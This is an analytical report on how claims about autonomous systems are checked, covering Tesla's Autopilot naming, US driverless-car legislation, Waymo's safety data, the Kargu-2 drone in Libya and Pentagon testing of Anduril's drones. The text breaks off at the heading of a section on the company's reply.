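Tesla has sold driver-assistance software called Autopilot since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2016. The systems that California later examined under these names were both Level 2. Of the five parts of an autonomy claim, "full" describes the share of the task but not supervision, which separates Level 2 from Level 4. "Capability" also makes the name a promissory claim, because customers were paying for software that Tesla had yet to finish. Tesla's website described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).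 Such a system would be at least Level 4, but Tesla's user manual called Autopilot's steering a "hands-on feature".

Liza Dixon's *Autonowashing* (2020) proposed the word "autonowashing", modelled on "greenwashing", for making unverified or misleading claims that misrepresent how much human supervision an automated system needs. By August 2021 the word had spread far enough for O'Toole (2021), in *Word*, to report it to the American Dialect Society's mailing list.

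The concept is useful because it draws attention to supervision, but Dixon's definition is too broad. It covers anyone who unknowingly repeats a wrong claim, yet Dixon calls the whole practice a form of disinformation, a word that usually implies intent. The definition also covers unverified claims, and nearly every claim about a new system is unverified until somebody outside the company has tested it.

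### What a name does to drivers

In a survey by AAA, the American motoring organisation, 40 percent of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car on their own (AAA's *What's In A Name?* (2018)). The survey did not compare the names with one another.

In *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2020) examined how the names of Level 2 driver-assistance systems affect what drivers think is safe. IIHS had interviewers telephone 2,005 drivers and ask each about two of five real systems, chosen at random and identified only by name. Of those asked about Autopilot, 48 percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 percent or fewer for each of the others. Six percent thought it would be safe to nap, compared with 3 percent for the others. Some may have recognised Autopilot as Tesla's and answered from what they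 had heard about the cars, so the name alone may not explain the whole gap. Drivers may also have underestimated Cadillac's Super Cruise. It was the only one of the five that did not warn drivers for letting go of the wheel, because it watched their eyes with a camera instead, yet at most a third of those asked about it thought letting go was safe.

Drivers might behave more carefully than their survey answers suggest. Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, put 90 drivers from the Washington area in a Cadillac equipped with Super Cruise, with the logos covered. None had driven a Level 2 car before. Half learned about the system as "AutonoDrive", from materials that stressed its capabilities and convenience. The other half learned about it as "DriveAssist", from materials that stressed its limits and the driver's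 responsibility. Both versions were accurate and included the important safety information. Everyone then drove about 31 miles of a Maryland toll road, where the system handed back control without advance warning at roughly the same point on each drive.

All but two of the 90 participants knew they had to keep watching the road. But the AutonoDrive group had more confidence in the car in all eight collision scenarios they were asked about, and more of them wrongly believed it would react to vehicles beside it. Global Fleet Management reported that 45 percent of the AutonoDrive group said the system would make them more comfortable using a handheld phone, compared with 13 percent of the DriveAssist group. On the road, the AutonoDrive drivers kept their hands and feet off the controls for longer and were more likely to take at least five seconds to respond when the system gave up control. A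 car at 60 mph travels 440 feet in five seconds.

The name and the emphasis of the training changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It does show that accurate information can leave people overconfident if it mostly describes what a system does well.

Driving the car did not reliably correct the mistake. Many of the differences between the groups persisted after the drive, and some grew. Singer and Jenness describe earlier German research that helps explain why. In a driving simulator, people who had read exaggerated descriptions of a cruise-control system trusted it less with each drive and ended up trusting it less than the other groups did. In a later study on real roads, drivers gradually forgot the limitations they had learned about but never encountered. Drivers seem to correct an exaggerated belief about a system only when they see it fail.

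The researchers also varied how people learned about the system, using a booklet, a video or a demonstration on the road. Those who had the demonstration found it the most useful, but they were also the most relaxed at the wheel and the least likely to respond promptly when the car handed back control. The study tested ninety motorists, and its findings may not apply to legislators, but Congress also learned about driverless cars partly through demonstrations.

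### The case put to Congress

Michael Burgess, the chairman of a House subcommittee, looked over a Tesla Model X at a self-driving car demonstration before the subcommittee's hearing in November 2016 (CollisionWeek's *U.S. House Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Self-Driving Cars* (2016)). The next hearing, on 14 February 2017, had witnesses from GM, Volvo, Toyota, Lyft and the nonprofit research organisation RAND. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the full committee, opened by quoting a news site that called self-driving cars "an inevitability".

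The companies argued that driverless cars could save thousands of lives a year by replacing drivers who drink, text or fall asleep. More than 35,000 people had died on American roads in 2015, they said, and human error was behind 94 percent of crashes. Ableson (2017), in *Statement to U.S. House Energy and Commerce Committee*, added that eight people would die on the roads during the hearing, and that "we are within reach of a solution".

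The 94 percent figure came from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. Its investigators looked for the last failure in the chain of events before each crash and usually assigned it to the driver. NHTSA cautioned that this was not the same as the cause. Speakers used the figure loosely, with Ableson applying it to fatal crashes and others to accidents in general. Even if human error did cause 94 percent of crashes, an automated driver would remove those errors but add its own, and in 2017 nobody knew how many. Representative Jan Schakowsky said at the hearing that human error must not be "replaced with vehicle error".

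Federal standards assumed a human driver, and Ableson warned that unless they changed, the technology could take years to reach the road, with thousands of avoidable deaths in the meantime. Volvo and Lyft complained that about twenty states had introduced fifty or sixty bills since the start of the year. They asked for federal rules to replace this patchwork, and GM and Lyft wanted more exemptions from existing standards.

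Nidhi Kalra of RAND was the only witness who did not represent a company, and she disclosed that her husband had co-founded a self-driving startup. She thought the cars could save many lives, but told the members that there was no practical way yet to prove a driverless car safe before it went on sale, and no agreement on how safe it should be. A year earlier, she and a RAND colleague had calculated how many miles of driving such proof would take. Crashes were killing about 1.1 Americans per 100 million miles driven. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that its true death rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that driverless cars were at least as safe as people, companies would need about 275 million miles without a death, and GM had just over 50 test cars. Kalra proposed treating the cars like teenage drivers, with limited permission at first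 and more as they proved safe.

### A House bill, a Senate bill and a federal order

The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote on 6 September 2017, after forty minutes of debate, according to ProPublica. The committee had approved it 54 to 0. The text and the debate are in the Congressional Record's *Safely Ensuring Lives Future Deployment and Research in Vehicle Evolution Act* (2017).

The bill gave the companies much of what they had asked for. It barred states from setting their own rules on the design, construction or performance of driverless cars, but left them in control of licensing, insurance and traffic law. Each manufacturer could put up to 25,000 exempted vehicles on the road in the first year, rising to 100,000 in the third, if it showed that they were at least as safe as ordinary cars. Companies had to send NHTSA a certification describing their test results, but NHTSA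 could not make them wait for its review before deploying. The bill required crash reports only for exempted vehicles, so the reporting rule would not have covered a Level 2 system such as Autopilot.

In the debate, Latta said that the drafters had held more than 300 meetings with car makers, technology companies, suppliers, disability groups, state officials and NHTSA. Greg Walden, who chaired the full committee, recalled riding with engineers in a car that drove "without any need for human intervention". Fred Upton of Michigan said, "The future of the automobile is here." Much of the urgency came from the idea that the cars were almost ready and only old rules were holding them back, though House members didn't need to believe any particular company's predicted date to vote for the bill.

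Critics had limited success. The National Governors Association and other state groups wrote two letters as the bill moved through the House (National Conference of State Legislatures, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicle Bill Expanding Federal Pre-emption*, 2017). Consumer Reports had asked Congress to override state law only where NHTSA had strong standards, and to require car makers to publish their safety data.

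Senators John Thune and Gary Peters had already announced, on the eve of the February hearing, that they were exploring a bill to clear "hurdles" for the technology, as FenderBender (2017) reported. Their AV START Act passed the Commerce Committee in October 2017 without opposition. Several Democratic senators then blocked a quick vote because they thought its safety protections were too weak. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking away. Thune and Peters tried and failed that December to attach the bill to other legislation, and both bills died when the Congress ended in January 2019.

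Later events partly tested GM's warning about timing. Waymo opened its driverless service in 2020 without a new federal law, using cars that still had steering wheels and so met the existing standards. Those standards did hold back cars without steering wheels. GM asked for an exemption for such a car in January 2018 and never received one.

In June 2021 NHTSA used its existing powers to order companies to report crashes. The order covered Level 2 systems as well as driverless ones, and applied if the system had been running within 30 seconds of the crash. Companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day of learning about them. Coverage depended on what a system did, so its product name made no difference. NHTSA's first release, a year later, listed 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems, 273 of them in Teslas. The counts cannot be used to rank the companies, because NHTSA had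 no mileage figures and Tesla's cars send crash data back automatically, while many others do not. Even so, officials now had crash reports that companies were legally required to file.

### California's case against Tesla

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) acted against the capability claim itself, filing accusations in November 2023 that Tesla had advertised its cars as if they could drive themselves. Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the two product names since 2014 and 2016 and had approved them by doing nothing, and that the case violated its right to free speech (Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023)). The first argument is a weak defence of the names, but it shows a risk of waiting, because Tesla could cite the regulator's seven years of silence as consent.

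An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and found both "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleading. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before a sales suspension would begin. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", a contradictory name, since a car that needs supervision is not fully self-driving.

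Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the suspension (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). The same month, Tesla asked a Los Angeles court to throw out the order, saying it "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled the company a false advertiser (Konnath, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*, 2026). In a separate case in October 2026, a federal appeals court overturned an order that had let Californian customers sue Tesla as a class over its self-driving claims (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026).

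### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had opened its robotaxi service to the public in 14 American cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

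The best figures on use come from California, which requires companies to report their rides. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, which raises doubts about the business and about Lyft's promise to Congress that congestion would fall.

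Waymo says little about the size of its fleet. Der letzte Führerscheinneuling's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) reproduces Bloomberg's city-by-city estimates, which total at least 3,600 cars, including more than 1,200 in San Francisco. In March 2018 Waymo said it would add as many as 20,000 Jaguars within a few years, enough for about a million trips a day. Its estimated fleet is also less than 4 percent of the number of cars the House bill would have let a single manufacturer exempt every year.

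Waymo's own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities and found about 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. Outsiders can check part of that figure, because the crashes also appear in the reports that NHTSA ordered in 2021. Serious crashes are rare enough that the true reduction could be a good deal smaller. The cars also make mistakes that a careful person would not. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after cars in Austin repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. The evidence so far supports the claim that driverless cars can be safer than human drivers in the places where Waymo runs them. It is weak evidence about other companies' cars, or about roads that Waymo has avoided.

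### Errors of date and errors of kind

Some of the failed forecasts described something that later happened, and were wrong only about the date or the company. Others described something that the machine in question could never do.

Google's 2015 hope was wrong only about the date, and not by much. GM and Ford were also wrong about their dates, 2019 and 2021, but another company now runs the kind of service they described. Tesla made a different kind of error in October 2016, when it announced that every car it was building had the hardware needed for full self-driving. It later replaced the computers in many of those cars, and in January 2025 Musk conceded that the replacements would need replacing too. Owners who had paid for the software would therefore have needed new computers as well as more time.

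A missed deadline looks the same in both cases, so a more informative test is whether any system has done the task at all, under stated conditions and without a person ready to take over. Waymo's did in autumn 2017, when the company began running cars with nobody in the driver's seat on public roads in Chandler, Arizona. The area was small, and the weather and wide suburban streets made driving easier. This was good evidence that cars could drive without a human, but not that a million robotaxis would be on the road in 2020.

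A legislator who dismissed every claim in 2018 would have been right about most of the dates, about Ford and Cruise, and about how few of the 100,000 exemptions a year would be used. But the legislator would have been wrong to dismiss the central claim, that cars could drive themselves, because the public could hail a car with no driver in Phoenix two years later. Before the cars arrived, that legislator would have seen no reason to require crash reports or fund the safety tests that Kalra had asked for.

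Dismissing the claims would also have meant overlooking an existing danger. Some Tesla owners behaved as if their cars could drive themselves, which they could not. A driver using Autopilot had died in Florida in 2016 after hitting the side of a truck, and a member of the safety board that investigated the crash worried that the name might lead drivers to think they didn't need to pay attention.

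## The Kargu-2 drone: from sales brochure to United Nations report

Claims about a weapon are harder to check than Waymo's main claim, which anyone in Phoenix could test by hailing a car and seeing that nobody was driving. The people who see a weapon work are mostly its operators and its targets. In late May 2021, based on one paragraph in a 548-page United Nations report, news outlets began reporting that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone might have hunted down people in Libya without human orders, which would have been a first.

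### What STM advertised

The Kargu, made by the Turkish defence company STM, is a loitering munition, a drone that can circle over an area before it dives at a target and explodes. It is a quadcopter that weighs about 7 kg, and one soldier can carry and launch it.

MilitaryLeak's *KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2018) carried STM's list of capabilities, which included an "autonomous and precise hit with minimal collateral damage". The drone was supposed to use image processing and machine learning against still or moving targets, such as "vehicle, person etc." sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020) listed "both autonomous and manual modes" and reported that the Turkish armed forces already had the drone. According to Airforce Technology, STM began preparing to deliver more than 500 of them to Turkey's security forces in June 2020. STM also announced that the Kargu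 had passed precision strike tests, and Shephard Media's *STM's Kargu passes precision strike test* reported that it could recognise and strike targets in crowded areas.

An "autonomous hit" can mean that a soldier marks a truck on a screen and the drone steers itself into it, which is close to what guided missiles have done for decades. It can also mean that a soldier sends the drone to an area and the software selects what to attack. STM's advertising fitted both meanings, so a buyer could assume the more impressive one.

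### Paragraph 63 and its sources

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigates breaches of the arms embargo for the Security Council, reported on the attack on Tripoli by Khalifa Haftar's forces and the counter-offensive by the UN-backed government, which Turkey armed and advised. In paragraph 63, the Panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability. A person picks the target for an ordinary fire-and-forget missile, but "find" implies that the weapon looks for the target itself.

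Because the Panel wrote "or", it is unclear which weapons hit whom. The Panel described how the drones were programmed, but it did not describe a particular attack or write that an autonomous drone had killed anyone.

The evidence for the drone's presence is better than the evidence for how it worked. The Panel's table of embargo violations lists the Kargu-2 as a transfer by Turkey, identified on 27 May 2020, and refers to annex 30, a one-page infographic. The Panel described its infographics as giving the details and evidence of the major violations. It may have used STM's material in this one, but the report's text does not show where the contents came from.

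The sentence about programming has no footnote of its own. A single footnote covers the whole passage on how embargo breaches changed the war. It lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank papers, the Panel's own analysis and social media commentary, but not STM. The next sentence, about electronic jamming, has its own footnote, which cites a confidential source. So a reader cannot tell whether somebody who had handled the drones in Libya told the Panel how they were programmed, or whether somebody repeated what STM had advertised.

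The Panel had little reason to settle whether the drone had acted autonomously. Sending any weapon to Libya broke the embargo, so the Panel's finding against Turkey would have been the same for a drone that a soldier steered all the way to the target.

### How a possible use became a killing

Some of the reporting was careful. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) said that the incident would be the debut of killer robots "if confirmed". But the headline of Trimble's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode*, in Aviation Week, presented the attack as fact, although the article's first sentence said only that a drone "may have attacked".

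The French defence site Theatrum Belli went further. Its article *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* has a question for a title but opens by stating that, according to the UN, an autonomous drone was used on 27 March 2020 to kill someone without human intervention. In the Panel's account, 27 March is the day Libya's prime minister announced the offensive. The Panel dated its identification of the Kargu-2 to two months later and mentioned no such death.

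James Vincent of The Verge checked the story against the report within days. Rešlová reprints his article in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Vincent pointed out that the Panel had not said outright that autonomous machines had killed people. Zak Kallenborn, one of the first to report the story, thought the report "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, but that outsiders did not necessarily know whether it had been. The government's side had also fired howitzers and rockets, which made it hard to attribute any casualty to one weapon.

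In this check, Vincent mistakenly wrote that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones. The Panel used that phrase to describe losses of the Pantsir S-1, an air-defence system.

Vincent quoted STM's advertising, including the line about vehicles and persons, as evidence that the Kargu-2 used AI to find targets, but also asked whether anyone should trust a brochure. Nobody has shown that STM's claims shaped the UN report, but they did shape the debate about it. Readers who saw the Panel's paragraph beside the maker's description could easily mistake them for two independent sources that agreed.

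### The denials

İsmail Demir, then the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, rejected the account. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, he said that the Turkish armed forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order and never engaged a target they could not identify with complete certainty. But he also said, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field." His denial concerned policy and left the Panel's claim about capability largely intact. It also concerned Turkish procedure, while the Panel was describing an offensive by Libyan government forces with Turkish advisers.

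STM also denied autonomous use, as Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported. STM's descriptions of the strike changed too. The two later brochures in the table are undated, so their dates are taken from timestamps in the file names.

| Date | How STM described the strike |
|---|---|
| 2018 | "Autonomous and precise hit with minimal collateral damage" |
| About August 2021 | "Precision strike with minimum collateral damage", "fully performed by the operator" |
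| About May 2026 | The drone detects radio transmitters autonomously and destroys them "under man-in-the-loop control" |

STM's *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, the first of these brochures, uses the word "autonomous" for the drone's navigation and no longer for the hit. Yet it also offers automatic target recognition, a sensor with automatic target selection, and software called KERKES that lets drones carry out missions without satellite navigation or a radio link. Without a radio link, an operator cannot watch or stop a strike, although they could have chosen the target before the link was lost. The brochure does not explain how the two claims fit together.

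A seller has reason to advertise autonomy before a sale, because it suggests a drone that keeps working when the enemy jams its radio. After an incident, the seller has reason to play it down, because it suggests legal trouble and nervous export customers. The change in wording fits that motive, but STM may also have always meant self-steering and become more precise once people misunderstood it. Its business does not seem to have suffered badly. Yaylali, in *STM secures first European export of Kargu and Alpagu loitering munitions*, reported a later contract with an unnamed European NATO country as part of an "autonomous systems project", and STM described the drone as "combat proven" in its 2026 brochure, *KARGU*.

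### Why nobody outside could settle it

A witness watching a drone dive on a truck would see the same thing whether a soldier steered the drone by video until impact, a soldier marked the truck on a screen and let the drone follow it, or the software selected the truck itself. As Kallenborn told Vincent, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually."

Wreckage would be of limited help in identifying the mode, because all three modes use the same camera and processor. A recording of the radio traffic could rule out live steering if it showed no signal, but it could not show whether a person or the software had picked the truck. To determine that, investigators would need the mission settings, the software version and the ground station logs, which the operator and the maker hold. The Panel had trouble getting far simpler records. It complained that requests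 for shipping documents usually went unanswered, and that Turkey, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates had either not replied to its questions about arms supplies or replied without detail.

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) concluded in *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* that it was "impossible to say" whether the attack counted as autonomous warfare. If the drones could carry out every step of a strike and tell targets apart by features such as faces, as the maker claimed, most definitions of autonomous weapons would cover them. If they only locked onto a target and followed it, they resembled heat-seeking missiles. UNIDIR guessed that the drones' actual capabilities lay somewhere in between, and it gave a contractor's claims about AI roughly the same weight as a hostile actor's assurance that a human is always in control.

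UNIDIR was less careful about reliability. It wrote that such drones would fail "constantly" in a setting as complex as Libya, and took their use as proof that armies will field this technology whether or not it is ready. UNIDIR may be right, but nobody had published a failure rate for the Kargu-2, and the argument depends heavily on assumptions about what the drones were doing.

Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, thought the argument over the first robot killing was a distraction. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he asked whether the drone could comply with the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to spare anyone wounded or surrendering. Image recognition might pick out uniforms, but members of armed groups often wear civilian clothes, and a farmer may carry a rifle. It might also detect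 a soldier dropping a weapon but miss one who was unconscious, a limitation that mattered in Libya because the targets were retreating. Nasu argued that a commander could avoid much of the problem by sending the drone only where no civilians were expected, and would be responsible for the attack either way.

This approach has a practical advantage, since investigators can often establish where a strike landed and who was nearby. But it still relies partly on the seller's claims. Whether the drone could recognise a surrender depends on its software, which Nasu described using STM's phrase about machine learning.

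### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. UNIDIR urged them to study the Libyan incident before the treaty's review in December 2021. It wanted them to work out how to certify such weapons and how to write rules for weapons that fall between automatic and autonomous.

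The ICRC proposed rules to the treaty's expert group that August, as Rešlová records. It wanted states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict, and to restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and the presence of civilians. It told the experts that armies mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, under close human supervision, and that the danger lay in where development was heading. It did not base its case on a first killing in Libya. The December review produced no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

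Later evidence has strengthened the general concern but has not settled what happened in Libya. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) reported that Russia and Ukraine have both used large numbers of loitering munitions with varying degrees of autonomy. It also found that governments and manufacturers were often vague about whether anyone had used the autonomous modes in combat. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) warned regulators that autonomous weapons are not a single type of mechanism, and *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) found that there is still no universally accepted definition or benchmark for deciding whether a weapon is fully autonomous.

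By autumn 2026 many governments wanted a treaty anyway. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that seven of them proposed a draft protocol within a year, and that Peru's ambassador proposed one by 2028. The Stop Killer Robots campaign ran the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) described those 98 more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one.

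The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia opposed a mandate for a binding treaty. On 21 November 2026 the parties instead told the expert group to draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. JURIST reported that Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. Nasu predicted in 2021 that a treaty would work only if states shared a political interest in it, and so far the United States and Russia do not share that interest.

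### Can anyone enforce a rule about autonomy?

UN guidance defines autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. If a rule applies only to weapons that meet this definition, a government accused of breaking it can answer, as Demir did, that a person chose the target. Investigators would need the mission records to show otherwise.

The ICRC's limits on place, time and type of target are easier to check, but they too would bind only autonomous weapons, so the accused could still claim that a soldier had been flying the drone. Applying the limits to every loitering munition would remove that defence, though armies that rely on piloted drones would probably refuse.

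A rule can still be useful when outsiders cannot verify compliance. Much of the law of war depends on facts that outsiders cannot see, such as what a commander knew, and courts have applied it years later using documents and witnesses. Governments that accept a rule may also write it into their training and purchasing requirements. But without a way to verify compliance, every arms maker would have a reason to label its weapons "man-in-the-loop" in brochures, regardless of what the software could do.

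Requiring records of who or what selected each target, and giving investigators those records, would be more useful than defining autonomy more precisely. American regulators did something similar when they ordered car makers to report crashes involving automated systems. But regulators can punish car makers, whereas a government at war may refuse to share its records, as Turkey's treatment of the Panel suggests. Buyers have more leverage because they can demand the logs and test the drone before they pay.

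## Drone makers and the Pentagon: claims, contracts and test results

The US Department of Defense is better placed than almost any other buyer to test a drone before paying for it. It owns test ranges, employs pilots and since 1983 has had an office that tests whether weapons work when ordinary troops use them. But it now buys much of its autonomous equipment through faster routes that can bypass that office, and in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's civilian posts by three-quarters. Anduril Industries, a Californian company that sells drones and the software to run them, has won large orders through these routes, and reporters have documented its test failures in unusual detail.

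### How the Pentagon buys an autonomous weapon

An ordinary weapons programme starts with a written requirement and can take more than a decade. Companies bid, and the winner builds the weapon. In a major programme, the law forbids full production until troops have tested the weapon in realistic conditions.

Prototype agreements are quicker because Congress has exempted them from most contracting rules. They usually work like this:

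1. A military office describes a problem, and companies answer with a short paper or a pitch.
2. The office picks one or more companies and pays them to build or adapt a prototype.
3. The companies demonstrate it, often at an exercise with troops.
4. If an official decides that the prototype succeeded, the office can order production from the same company without a new competition, provided it held one at the start.

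Officials also rely on companies' promises at the first step, but that step only funds a prototype. A company's own statement can do the most damage when officials accept it in place of a test in deciding whether to start production. Under the Pentagon's guide to these agreements, a prototype can count as successful if it met the project's key technical goals or the agreed measures of success, or achieved some other result good enough to justify production. None of these requires an operational test by an outsider. A company that helped set the goals, and whose engineers ran the demonstration, may have supplied most of the evidence for its own success.

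The Pentagon also has a "middle tier" of acquisition. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) describes it as a streamlined process that bypasses traditional steps.

In August 2023 the Pentagon, as the buyer, promised that its new Replicator programme would deliver thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years. Bajak (2023) wrote in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that the programme faced "immense technological and personnel challenges". By the deadline it had delivered hundreds of drones.

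In April 2025, the Navy unit that bought the drone boats announced on LinkedIn that a software demonstration had succeeded, calling it "a major step forward". That summer, one of the boats suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat pulling it, throwing the captain into the sea. Weeks later, in a July test off California, one boat stalled and another hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water, as videos obtained by Reuters show. After the collision, the Pentagon's innovation unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, an established defence company that supplied some of the control software.

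Under a plan announced in December 2025 for a later programme, Drone Dominance, military operators would fly competing attack drones and the Pentagon would then buy from the best performers. This is much closer to a test than a company demonstration is, although it suits cheap drones that an army can afford to crash.

### The test office and its cuts

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests of major weapons and reports to Congress every year, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The watchdog group POGO distinguishes operational testing, which evaluates whether a weapon will be useful in combat, from checks of its technical specifications. A drone could meet its specified range and still be useless if soldiers cannot launch it in the rain or the enemy can jam it.

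In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent test office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times (2025). He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). The order also ended the office's support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which stopped its work for the office and faced layoffs, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*.

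The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on the results of the cuts in June 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, quoted its audit at length in a protest letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Authorised civilian posts had fallen from 126 to 30, and the number of programmes the office oversaw had fallen from 265 to 173, so the workload rose from about two programmes per civilian post to nearly six. Some staff told GAO that they were now covering kinds of warfare they did not know. They had also lacked access for about two months to the central test data, which the institute had managed.

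GAO warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". It was also concerned that the armed services might be using the middle tier and other rapid prototyping to avoid operational tests. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts were on the office's list, as Scanlon also reported. The letter is partisan, but these figures are GAO's. Warren and Norcross wrote that as of May 2026 the Pentagon had offered no analysis to justify the cuts.

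By the end of July, the office's annual reports were no longer on its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). Congress, journalists and foreign buyers had been able to compare those reports with companies' marketing claims.

### What Anduril claimed for the Altius

The Altius is a winged drone that can launch from the ground, an aircraft or a ship and carry a camera or a warhead. Anduril called it battle-ready. The company's founder, Palmer Luckey, said in March 2025 that Altius drones had "taken out hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets".

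That November, a military plane released an Altius over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to test whether it could fly and carry out surveillance. It nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiralled to earth in a separate test soon afterwards. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* revealed both crashes, citing an Air Force test summary. On the day of the demonstration, the Pentagon announced another Altius purchase worth up to $50 million.

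The timing may not be as bad as it looks, because officials must have prepared the purchase before the crashes, and the contract covered testing and training as well as drones. But the timing does show that the order didn't depend on that day's result.

Anduril sent about 100 Altius drones to Ukraine in 2023. Front-line soldiers of the SBU, Ukraine's security service, stopped using them in 2024 after finding that the drones crashed and missed targets, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. But Britain's defence ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian Navy was satisfied with a later batch for use in the Black Sea. Ukraine's armed forces treat weapons performance as secret and would not comment.

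Luckey's statement and the soldiers' complaints could both be true. Suppose ten drones each destroyed a radar worth $20 million. The total would be $200 million whether Ukraine had launched 20 drones or 200, but the hit rate would be 50 percent in the first case and 5 percent in the second. A soldier deciding whether to rely on the drone needs to know the hit rate, but Luckey gave only the value of the targets. Similarly, Anduril said the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but did not give the results of those flights.

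### What Anduril claimed for Lattice

Anduril's Lattice software connects its drones, sensors and operators. In written testimony to a House committee in September 2023, the company's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, said that manually piloted drones need crews of a dozen and that AI and autonomy "can reverse that equation" (Schimpf (2023)), implying that one person could run a dozen drones.

In May 2025, the Navy set out to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Anduril's Lattice software. More than a dozen rejected their instructions and automatically idled, leaving them adrift as a hazard to other vessels. Crews worked through the night and were still towing boats to shore at nine the next morning. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the company corrected the software configuration immediately and someone vetted it. The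 Wall Street Journal reported this on 27 November 2025, in an article excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*.

Stopping may be the right response when software receives an instruction it can't interpret, and the Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. But the sailors also listed "contracting performer misguidances (Anduril Industries)" among the problems, meaning they thought the company's staff had misled them. That is a more serious complaint than a software fault, because the people running the boats in an exercise like this may depend on the contractor's engineers to tell them what the system can safely do.

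Reuters (2025) reported in October that an Army memo had called a battlefield communications system from Anduril and the software company Palantir "very high risk".

### The company's reply

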